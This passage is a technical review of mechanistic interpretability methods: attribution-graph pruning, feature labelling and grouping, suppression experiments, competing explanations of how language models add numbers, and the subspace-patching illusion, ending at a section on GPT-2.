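Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If a "say DAG" feature supplies half the input to the output token, and a "Digital" feature supplies 20% of the input to "say DAG", this path gives "Digital" an influence of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. With all the shares in a matrix *A*, the influence over paths of every length is

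*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

The program keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for a set share of the total influence on the output, then does the same for edges. Ameisen and colleagues call their default thresholds arbitrary. They chose the values by hand, trying to preserve important paths while keeping the graph small enough to read.

The graph completeness score shows how much pruning loses. It is the share of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output, that does not come from errors. Pruned nodes count as errors. These figures are for a similar prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

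| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 removes about three-quarters of the nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17. At 0.7 there are only 27 nodes to label, but 42% of the weighted input is missing. The researcher has to decide how much of the computation to leave out to make the graph readable. Pruning also ignores the sign of an edge, so a surviving node may work against the answer.

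The type of transcoder affects the graph too. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contains a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph collapses these into features in the first layer, which makes it easier to read but hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If the original model contains this chain, the CLT graph misrepresents how the model works.

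### Labelling the features behind "DAG"

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) point out in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that human readers often work backwards from the output. The reader first has to decide which token to explain. This model's tokeniser uses a separate marker for capital letters, so the target in the acronym example is the lower-case token "dag".

Tracing back from that token leads to a "say DAG" feature, and from there to features for parts of the acronym, such as "say DA_" and "say _A", where the underscore stands for any letter. These receive input from features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", so the graph has three main paths, one for each word. Two other groups of features also promote the answer. One is active inside acronyms, and the other responds to an N at the start of an acronym, which the prompt already supplies.

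In the graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph can't show. The researcher has to judge whether the connection is missing because the model ignores the word or because the method can't capture its effect.

Input features, which respond to particular words, and output features, which promote particular tokens, are the easiest to label. Features in the middle layers are usually more abstract, so the researchers looked at their connections in the graph as well as the usual text examples and output tokens. They sometimes started with automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Even imperfect labels helped them find structure, though they mislabelled several arithmetic features when they relied on text examples alone.

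One prompt often gives too little evidence to label a feature. In the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a feature in Gemma-2-2B is active on "is" and looks like a detector for that word. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested the feature on five related prompts. It also responded to "as" and "the", and they labelled it "Say (capital)" because "capital" came next after these words.

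A feature's effect on the output can also contradict what its text examples suggest. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a late feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active when "Austin" is likely to come next but makes the model less likely to say it. Anyone who labelled the feature from its examples alone would probably call it "say Austin", the opposite of its effect.

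Short excerpts may also leave out text that matters to neurons in later layers. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the eight preceding tokens could explain a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

### Grouping features by what matters on the prompt

Three features are active on the word "Digital" in the acronym prompt. They respond to different capitalisations and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers therefore merge them into one supernode. The differences between them might matter on another prompt. For example, Lindsey and colleagues place a feature for law and government in Texas in a "Texas" group when the question is about the state's capital, although its legal meaning could be the important part in another context.

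Ameisen and colleagues group features that respond to similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or share connections, depending on the claim they want to make. They generally want the members of a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically by the vectors the features write and by their connections in the graph, but found no automated method that produced all the groupings they needed. One of their groups for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

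Supernodes partly compensate for features that are too narrow. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features generally became more specific as the CLT grew. A "say during" supernode would rejoin a concept that the dictionary had split. It could also impose a category that the model doesn't use, and the paper leaves readers to judge whether its groups make sense.

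The final diagram contains even less than the pruned graph. Researchers leave out features they consider boring, such as those that merely respond to mathematical text in addition prompts, even though they are necessary for the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure how much of the model's behaviour these simplified diagrams explain. A completeness score of 0.70 for a pruned graph therefore does not apply to the diagram printed in a paper.

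### Testing the explanation by suppression

Next, the researchers changed the features in the original model. For each supernode, they reversed the sign of every feature's activation and measured the effect on the other supernodes and the output. Suppressing the features for a word reduced the activity of the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" affected "say DA_", as expected from the graph.

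The researchers chose the strength of these interventions largely by trial. Setting features to zero was often too weak to change the model's answer, possibly because the features captured only part of the mechanism. Even reversing the sign of "say _A", which contains one feature compared with six in "say D_", had only a minor effect on the output. Multiplying its activation by −5 did change the output, so the same group can look unimportant or important depending on the strength chosen.

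They also had to choose which layers to change, because a CLT feature writes to many of them. Their method, constrained patching, computes the altered MLP outputs once, holds them fixed up to a chosen end layer, and lets the model run normally from there. Ending the range too early leaves out some of the feature's effect, while ending it too late also holds fixed the features that were meant to respond. The "Analytics" features, for example, mostly affect the output through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and beyond. The researchers expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range extended.

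For each supernode, Ameisen and colleagues chose the end layer that suppressed the output most, so they report the largest effects from a search rather than typical ones. This makes confirmation easier. A stricter test would run the same search on randomly chosen groups of features. Some of the agreement with the graph is also automatic, because with attention frozen, a direct effect on a feature within the range follows from the same linear weights that produced the edge. The informative results are the indirect effects further downstream, especially on the model's output.

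Lindsey and colleagues reduce another source of bias by fixing their feature labels and groups before they measure any effects. Otherwise a researcher could keep moving features between groups until the experiment worked.

### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found a two-step path in Claude 3.5 Haiku. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". An explanation can pass these tests and still leave out another route to the answer.

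These results are good evidence that the model uses the Texas step, but they don't show that every path goes through it. The graph also has direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". A 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reports the same combination in Gemma-2-2B. Given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", it activates "Texas" and then "say Austin", while other paths run directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

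A researcher who wants to know whether the model can reason in two steps could reasonably draw only the longer path. Predicting what happens when the Texas step fails would also require the shortcut. Suppression experiments can help distinguish parallel paths from a chain. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "sport" and "Michael Jordan" groups in turn. Each suppression had a large effect on the answer "basketball" but a comparatively small effect on the other group, as expected for parallel paths. In a chain, suppressing the earlier group would also weaken the later one.

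### Graphs that miss the important step

Some graphs are easy to read but don't explain why the model chose its output. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph connects "Sally" in the first sentence to the output "Sally", but does not show why the model copied that word and not another. Earlier research on small transformers had found the likely mechanism, an attention head that looks for a previous "Aunt" and copies the word after it. The graph leaves this step out because the choice happens in the attention pattern, which the method holds fixed.

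The same problem is harder to spot in a multiple-choice question. The researchers asked in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three features that seem to respond to correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. How the model gets from them to the letter is still partly conjecture, but it may tag "B" and "1945" as belonging together and use the tag to retrieve the letter.

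In both cases, the warning sign is a short path from a word in the prompt to the same word in the answer, when the researcher wants to know how the model selected that word. More labelling of the same graph will not show this, so the researcher has to study the attention heads or use another method. Neuronpedia's graphs with attention features for Qwen3-1.7B are one attempt to show how the model makes the selection.

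Missing features are easier to notice because they leave many error nodes in the graph. In one example, the model refused a request, written with scrambled letters, for a program to search for passwords. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The CLT's training data probably contained little text like this. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

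A mechanism can also depend on a feature being inactive, but the standard graph shows only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features do not appear in the graph, so a reader with only that graph would have no reason to suspect they exist. The researchers found them by pairing prompts about Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, and examining the features active in at least one prompt of each pair. Choosing a good contrast requires a hypothesis, which makes the method less useful for open-ended exploration.

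### How well the graphs predict the model

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs more systematically. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much the activity of later features changed. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The graph is evidently a useful guide to which features influence each other. But the comparison ignored the direction of each change, so it does not show how often the graph correctly indicates whether one feature promotes or suppresses another.

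A second test gave less favourable results. The researchers made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. A single edge between nearby layers therefore deserves more trust than a long chain through the network, even if every label in the chain looks sensible.

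Neither figure measures how often a researcher learns something from a graph. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they stress that their published examples are successes. This informal estimate depends on what the team found satisfying and which prompts it chose, so it may not hold for another group or model. The cause of a failure can also be unclear. The team found features for planned rhyming words in about half the poems it examined. In the other half, the CLT may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned ahead.

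Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare a single-prompt graph to an "execution trace", a record of one run of a program. To learn how a model finds state capitals in general, a researcher has to compare many graphs and decide which differences matter.

### Automating the grouping

Comparing many graphs by hand is slow because annotating one can take a researcher one to two hours. Since 2025, several teams have automated the grouping step, which is a narrower task than explaining a whole circuit, as some AI agents try to do.

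Patel and colleagues use GPT-5 mini to describe each feature from five text examples and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. GPT-5 mini also groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and then reviews the result. Processing a heavily pruned graph this way costs about five cents. The written instructions include many of a human reader's habits, such as keeping "say Texas" separate from "Texas" and discarding features that only reflect grammar.

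The researchers tested this on 100 Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for the capital of the state or country containing a given place. In 97 cases, the pipeline produced a group for the intermediate state or country. It missed relevant features in two others, and the remaining graph contained none. GPT-5 mini receives the prompt and can presumably link Dallas to Texas, so a group named "Texas" would be weak evidence on its own. The researchers therefore also changed the groups' activity. Setting it to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling it raised that probability.

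They also compared the pipeline with human annotations of 15 graphs. A judge model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It chose correctly 67% of the time for human groups and 81% for the pipeline's groups of similar size, compared with 10% by chance. This test favours the pipeline because the pipeline groups features by their descriptions, while a human reader may have grouped features with different descriptions because of their connections.

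Groups can be coherent enough to score well and still reveal almost nothing about how the model works, as happened with addition. On about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of the pipeline's 1,885 groups had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most names referred to digits or symbols in the prompt. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the judge picked the right feature 87% of the time. Patel and colleagues note that their method ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its connections to other features, all of which human readers use.

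The method in *ADAG* does use information about causes and effects. For each neuron, Arora and colleagues calculate which input tokens contributed to its activity and which output tokens it promoted or suppressed, over a set of prompts. If *p* is the similarity of two neurons' inputs on a prompt and *q* the similarity of their effects, with negative values set to zero, the combined score is

2*pq* / (*p* + *q*)

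The score is high only if both similarities are high, which helps enforce the rule that members of a group should push in the same direction. When the researchers made 16 groups from prompts about state capitals, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. But the researchers still choose the number of groups by hand, and their choice affects how likely "Texas" and "Dallas" are to end up in the same group.

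They also compared human and language model labels for eight groups, scoring each label by how well another model could use it to predict the group's behaviour. Human and language model labels described what activates a group about equally well, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. The language model's labels were better at describing effects on the output, with an average of 0.81 against 0.65 for humans. Human labels were better for some groups, including the inputs to "say Austin".

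Birardi and Paulo group features by how they respond to a few related prompts. They use written thresholds to assign each feature one of four roles, such as detecting a word or promoting an output, so a researcher can check why a feature was put in its group. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes, with a completeness of 0.83. A human annotation of the same prompt has 21 features in five supernodes and a completeness of 0.70. The automatic version explains more of the graph but uses over 20 times as many features.

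They tested the groups by trying to change the model's answer. In prompts about a city in one of the other 49 states, they suppressed that state's features and amplified the ones for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model switched to Austin in 40 cases with the automatic groups for the Dallas prompt and 38 with the human ones, too small a difference to favour either. Random features from the same layers never caused the switch, and choosing the most influential features caused it in six cases at most, so the labels added something beyond the influence scores.

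The researchers then applied the same method to swaps between all 50 states and to three other kinds of question:

| Question | Swaps tested | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book a character appears in | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
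| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

A success means at least one setting worked. The researchers tried up to seven combinations of groups for each swap and searched for a better strength when the first one failed. They ran the same kind of search on the random features, which makes the comparison much more convincing than the success rates alone. They also let attention change during the experiment, so frozen attention patterns cannot account for the results. The poor result for paintings shows that rules developed on state capitals don't transfer equally well to every factual question. None of these tasks resembles the planning or refusal behaviour that people had studied by hand.

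When annotation takes less effort, it becomes practical to look for mechanisms nobody has predicted. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had another language model, GPT-5.4, score them for hidden steps, competing answers and other signs of interesting structure. They reviewed the top 10 and considered two worth presenting. In one, the model completed a sentence about a highway with "Fork" while features for rivers were active, although the prompt did not mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They took this as a sign that the model had planned ahead, but they did not report suppressing the river features to test this.

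## Adding 36 and 59: wrong labels and rival explanations

A feature label based on text examples can be wrong about text the researchers never saw. For sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, researchers can check a label completely by recording what the feature does on all 10,000 problems. When Ameisen and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found numerous mistakes in their earlier labels. Other researchers have explained addition in terms of single neurons or geometric shapes, and their explanations look quite different from Anthropic's.

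### Plotting a feature over every sum

The main prompt was "calc: 36+59=". The prefix "calc:" helps Anthropic's small 18-layer model, and the researchers kept it for Haiku to compare the two models. Haiku answers all of these addition prompts correctly, and the small model gets 98.6% right.

An operand plot is a grid of 100 by 100 cells, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. The colour of each cell shows how active a feature is at the equals sign for that pair of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues adapted the plot from Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, who had used it for neurons. Within this set of prompts, it describes a feature's activity completely. A feature that exactly matched its label would produce one of these patterns:

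| Label | Pattern in the plot | Active pairs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First number is 36 | One straight line | 100 |
| First number ends in 6 | Ten parallel lines | 1,000 |
| First number ends in 6 and second in 9 | A grid of separate points | 100 |
| Sum ends in 5 | Diagonal stripes | 1,000 |
| Sum is about 92 | A diagonal band | Depends on the width of the band |

### Three paths to 95

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 starts with features for the exact numbers, their last digits and their approximate sizes. One path handles only the last digits: features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a "6 plus 9" feature, which promotes "sum ends in 5". The other two paths work with approximate sizes, one more precisely than the other, and lead to features for a sum of about 92. The results combine in the last layers. The approximate paths don't have to give an exact value, because 95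 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

To see whether the model adds other numbers in the same way, Ameisen and colleagues also calculated virtual weights, which are connections between features that do not depend on the prompt:

*V*(*s*→*t*) = (Σ *W*dec(*s*, *l*)) · *W*enc(*t*), summed over the layers *l* between *s* and *t*

The sum in brackets is everything the source feature *s* writes before the target *t* reads the residual stream. Many large virtual weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect. The researchers removed most of this interference by keeping only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. They could then interpret most of the connections. For example, features for "sum ends in 5" receive input from "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8". Almost none of the features represent the full answer until the very last layers.

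### Why one step cannot produce "sum equals 5"

The "6 plus 9" feature is a lookup feature, so called because it works like one entry in an addition table. It might seem simpler for the model to go straight from the two numbers to the sum, but a feature that adds up its inputs and then applies a threshold cannot do this. Before the threshold, its value for the numbers *x* and *y* has the form

*f*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*x*) + *v*(*y*) + *c*

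where *u*(*x*) is the contribution of the first number, *v*(*y*) that of the second, and *c* is a constant. The functions *u* and *v* can take any values at all. Now suppose the feature should be active whenever the sum is 5, which includes 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Adding the two values gives

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *u*(1) + *u*(2) + *v*(3) + *v*(4) + 2*c* = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4)

If both values on the left are above zero, the total on the right is too, so at least one of its two terms must be above zero. The feature will therefore also fire on 1 + 3 = 4 or on 2 + 4 = 6. The same argument works for any other threshold. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

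A lookup feature avoids the problem because it responds to only one combination of digits. For "6 plus 9", let *u* be 1 if the first number ends in 6 and 0 otherwise, let *v* be 1 if the second ends in 9 and 0 otherwise, and let *c* be −1.5. The total *u* + *v* + *c* is 0.5 when both digits match and negative otherwise. In a second step, a feature for "sum ends in 5" can respond to any of the lookup features whose digits add up to 5 or 15.

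The argument applies to transcoder features because of how they are built. Ameisen and colleagues believe it also applies to the model's neurons, which would make the lookup step a property of the model, not just of their method. Whether it does depends on the type of MLP, as later work on Llama shows.

### Mistakes that text examples could not reveal

Before using operand plots, the researchers interpreted the "6 plus 9" feature as "sum ends in 5". The mistake is easy to make because whenever the feature is active on a correct sum, the next number ends in 5. The two labels differ only on cases such as 37 + 58, where the sum ends in 5 but the feature is inactive. Examples chosen because they activate the feature will never include these cases. The difference is obvious on the full grid of operand pairs, because the wrong label predicts activity on ten times as many pairs.

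An intervention on 36 + 59 would not have exposed the mistake either, because suppressing the feature should disturb the last digit of the answer whichever label is correct. A researcher would have to repeat the test on a sum like 37 + 58 to tell the two labels apart.

Ameisen and colleagues also found it hard to distinguish between features for approximate size that differed only in precision. Sometimes they could not tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or whether those numbers were just common in the text examples. They expect labels to be considerably worse in areas such as refusals, where dozens of features may differ slightly and nobody can list every possible input. A broad label like "harmful request" may cover several features that do different jobs at different depths in the model. The addition results make this likely, but they don't measure how often it happens.

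Researchers can sometimes partly check a label by varying the relevant quantity themselves. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. They found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but could not tell how the features differed by reading examples. They saw the differences once they wrapped the same prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and plotted each feature against position in the line. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, did a similar study on open models, compared position features with their automatic descriptions, and found more labelling failures.

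### Suppressing the 6 and the 9

To test the separate paths, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of one group of features at a time. Reversing the last-digit features of either number suppressed the "6 plus 9" features and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the approximate-size features mostly intact. Reversing the approximate-size features had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the model handles the last digit and the approximate size separately, at least on this prompt.

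The answers were harder to interpret. With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, and with the "ends in 9" features suppressed, it answered 91. The first answer would make sense if the tens digit survived on the other paths and the model added the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 = 18 ends in 8. But the same reasoning predicts 92 for the second answer, since 6 + 6 = 12 ends in 2.

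The researchers reported the mismatch and warned readers not to put much weight on such "numerology". The explanation was devised after the fact and failed on the only other case they reported. If they had published only the first result, many readers would probably have accepted the explanation, because it accounts for both digits of a surprising answer. Reversing a feature can also put the model in a state that no ordinary sum produces, so its answer may have no simple arithmetic meaning.

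Other interventions gave less precise but more predictable results. Reversing the "6 plus 9" features spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, as expected if the approximate paths were still working without a reliable last digit. Reversing the feature for a sum ending in 95 spread the answers over a wider range.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion by studying neurons in four open models, including Llama3-8B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They first used activation patching to find the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, the circuit they found reproduced an average of 96% of the model's performance across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. About 200 neurons in each middle and late MLP layer, or 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to get the answers right.

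Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of answers that fit it. One is active on subtraction prompts whose result is between 150 and 180, so it slightly raises the score of 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68. Others respond to even numbers or to a first number within a particular range. Together, the neurons give the correct answer the highest score, though no single neuron determines it. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and describe it as something between a general algorithm and memorised answers.

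The researchers defined the types of pattern by looking at plots, then used a program to match neurons to those types. The program counted a neuron as a match if the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with the prompts the pattern predicted, using a threshold of 0.6. It classified 91% of the important neurons. Because people chose the patterns and the threshold, some matches could be accidental, so the ablations are better evidence. When the researchers removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on prompts that fitted the pattern, and by less on other prompts.

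Nikankin and colleagues also tested why the method sometimes fails. The sums a model gets wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it gets right, although the researchers had thought that too few heuristics might apply to them. The neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer on the sums the model gets wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their categories reflect patterns people can recognise, which may not be the ones the model uses.

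Ameisen and colleagues used transcoder features and found many of the same heuristics. They also found connections that this account lacks, in the form of lookup features that link the heuristics for the inputs to those for the sum. They call the result a "graph of heuristics".

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and found that a number *a* has an activation vector close to *C* times this list:

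[*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …], with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here *C* is a matrix fitted to the model. The first entry increases steadily with the number, and each cosine and sine pair traces a circle that repeats every *T* numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. This version has four circles, so it has nine entries.

The circles work like clock dials. On the dial with ten positions, 36 points to 6 and 59 points to 9, and moving 9 positions on from 6 gives 5. On the dial with 100 positions, moving 59 positions on from 36 gives 95. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 move the helices for both numbers to the last token. MLPs 14–18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into an answer.

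The evidence for the representation is strong. Patching the fitted helix into GPT-J in place of the real activations raised the logit of the correct answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. A standard summary using the nine directions of greatest variation reached 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not have this effect. The helix did worse than the standard summary on three of five other tasks, including integer division, so it probably isn't the only way these models represent numbers.

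The evidence for the calculation is weaker. Turning a dial requires something like the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

in which a quantity from one number multiplies a quantity from the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to important neurons with helices and recovered about 75% of the performance, but could not isolate this multiplication in the model. They accept that it may be one method among several, especially in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less effect.

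GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both this study and the one by Nikankin and colleagues, so differences between models cannot fully explain the different findings. Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons by the prompts that activate them and found a collection of rules, while this study fitted a curve to the activations as a whole and found a rotation.

### How a transcoder can shatter a curve

In their 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues treat the contrast with the helix as a warning about transcoders. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information with few active features, but not for keeping geometric relationships visible. The transcoder can therefore "shatter" a circle into separate features, each covering a short stretch. A graph made of such features might predict the right answer for every prompt without showing that the numbers lie on a circle.

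Experiments with SAEs, which are also trained to use few features at once, show how this happens. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs trained on points from a circle could slightly lower their training loss by dividing the circle among more features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained SAEs on artificial data made of known curves and surfaces. The SAEs described a whole shape with a small, fixed group of features only when about four features were active at once in this test. With fewer, the shape was split across unrelated groups, and with more, many redundant features covered each point. The researchers found a mixture of these outcomes in SAEs for real language models. They also point out that an SAE with low reconstruction error must have preserved the geometry, although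 a person looking at one feature at a time can't see it.

The line-breaking study is the clearest case where researchers recovered the geometry from the features. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that together track how many characters Haiku has written on the current line, usually with two or three active at a time. When they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. The ten features were spaced along this curve and could closely reconstruct it. When the researchers replaced only the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for a different count, the model broke the line in a different place, so the model uses the curve.

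The geometric description also made the next step easier to understand. An attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the line width, at a small offset. This lets the head detect that the line is nearly full, whatever its width. Described in terms of features, the same operation becomes a long list of connections between individual counts and widths. That description is true but more complicated than it needs to be, and Gurnee and colleagues call the extra detail a "complexity tax."

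The researchers still needed the features, though. Their first attempt used only probes and patching, and it went badly because they did not know which quantities to look for. The features led them to the character count and the line width, and only then could they look for curves. Dictionaries of different sizes also produced similar features here, without the endless subdivision that the circle experiments suggest is possible.

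### How far the explanations agree

Much of the apparent conflict over addition comes from describing the same information in different ways. A feature for "ends in 6" marks one position on the ten-position dial, and a neuron that responds to even sums marks half of the two-position dial. Ameisen and colleagues regard the helix as complementary to their own account and note that plots of some of their features resemble those of Kantamneni and Tegmark's neurons. But features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95 can't be described simply in terms of dials, which suggests that the helix account is incomplete. Conversely, some of the weaker repeating features may be artifacts of how the transcoder approximates a circle.

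The calculations are harder to reconcile than the representations. Looking up 6 + 9 in a table and multiplying cosines are different procedures, even if they give the same answer for every pair of digits. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, come closest to connecting them. They found that 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Removing them cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the MLP cut it only to 86%.

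At this layer, the 28 neurons and the circles are parts of one mechanism. The neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. A plot of a single neuron's activity looks like a heuristic, such as "an even number plus an odd number", but the outputs of a whole group add up to point to the answer's position on that group's circle.

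Llama's neurons can also escape the parallelogram constraint. They belong to a gated MLP, in which each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream *h* and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(*p* · *h*) × (*q* · *h*)

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged, shrinks large negative ones towards zero, and keeps the sign. The product is positive when both readings have the same sign. If one reading changes sign when the first number goes from 1 to 2, and the other when the second number goes from 3 to 4, the neuron can be positive on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 and negative on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. Features in a transcoder trained to imitate this MLP have no such multiplication and would need intermediate steps to produce this pattern. So lookup features in a gated model's graph could come from the transcoder and not from the model.

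Feucht and colleagues found signs that the neurons use the multiplication. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number with *p* and the other with *q*, as the trigonometric identity would require. But on ordinary sums, all 28 mixed the two numbers in both readings, so the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate is still not fully explained.

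The questions about months also show that the geometry of a representation can mislead researchers about how a model computes. Llama represents the months in a circle, but it does not work out "six months after August" by moving six places around it. When Feucht and colleagues patched the relevant activity from that question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. It had treated August as 8, added 6 and left the conversion to February for later layers.

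Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so none of this establishes which procedure Haiku uses. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) suggests that models may not all add in the same way. Its researchers trained models on addition from scratch. Models that wrote the answer as several tokens developed circular representations, because each token required a sum modulo 1,000. When the answer fitted in one token, several strategies worked, and the representation a model learned depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights during training.

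## An intervention that works for the wrong reason: the subspace patching dispute

Gurnee and colleagues relied partly on patching to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curve in its activations to count characters. Many studies rely mainly on the same inference, that a model uses a direction if patching that direction changes the output as predicted. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda) showed that this inference can fail.

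A subspace patch replaces only part of an activation vector. Take a direction *v* of length 1, an activation *h* on the current prompt and an activation *h*′ on another prompt. The patched activation is

*h* + (*v* · *h*′ − *v* · *h*) *v*

The patch overwrites one number, the extent of the activation along *v*, and leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged.

### A toy network that copies its input

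Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has one input, three hidden units and one output. For an input *x*, the hidden units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals *x*, and the third unit is the one that carries this value to the output.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on *x* = 1, patches in activity from *x* = 5, and hopes to find where the network stores *x*. Patching unit three gives an output of 5, as it should. Now take the direction that mixes units one and two equally, *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations extend 1/√2 and 5/√2 along it, so the patch adds

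(4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0)

The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Judged by the output alone, this direction stores *x* as well as unit three does.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit three | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Units one and two, whole | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mix of units one and two | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

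Unit one is causally disconnected, meaning that it changes with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit two is dormant, so it could change the output but is zero for every input. Patching along the mix of the two units takes the difference in unit one between the two inputs and writes half of it into unit two, which then changes the output. When the researcher patches both units in full, unit two stays at zero and the output does not change.

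### The same pattern in GPT-2

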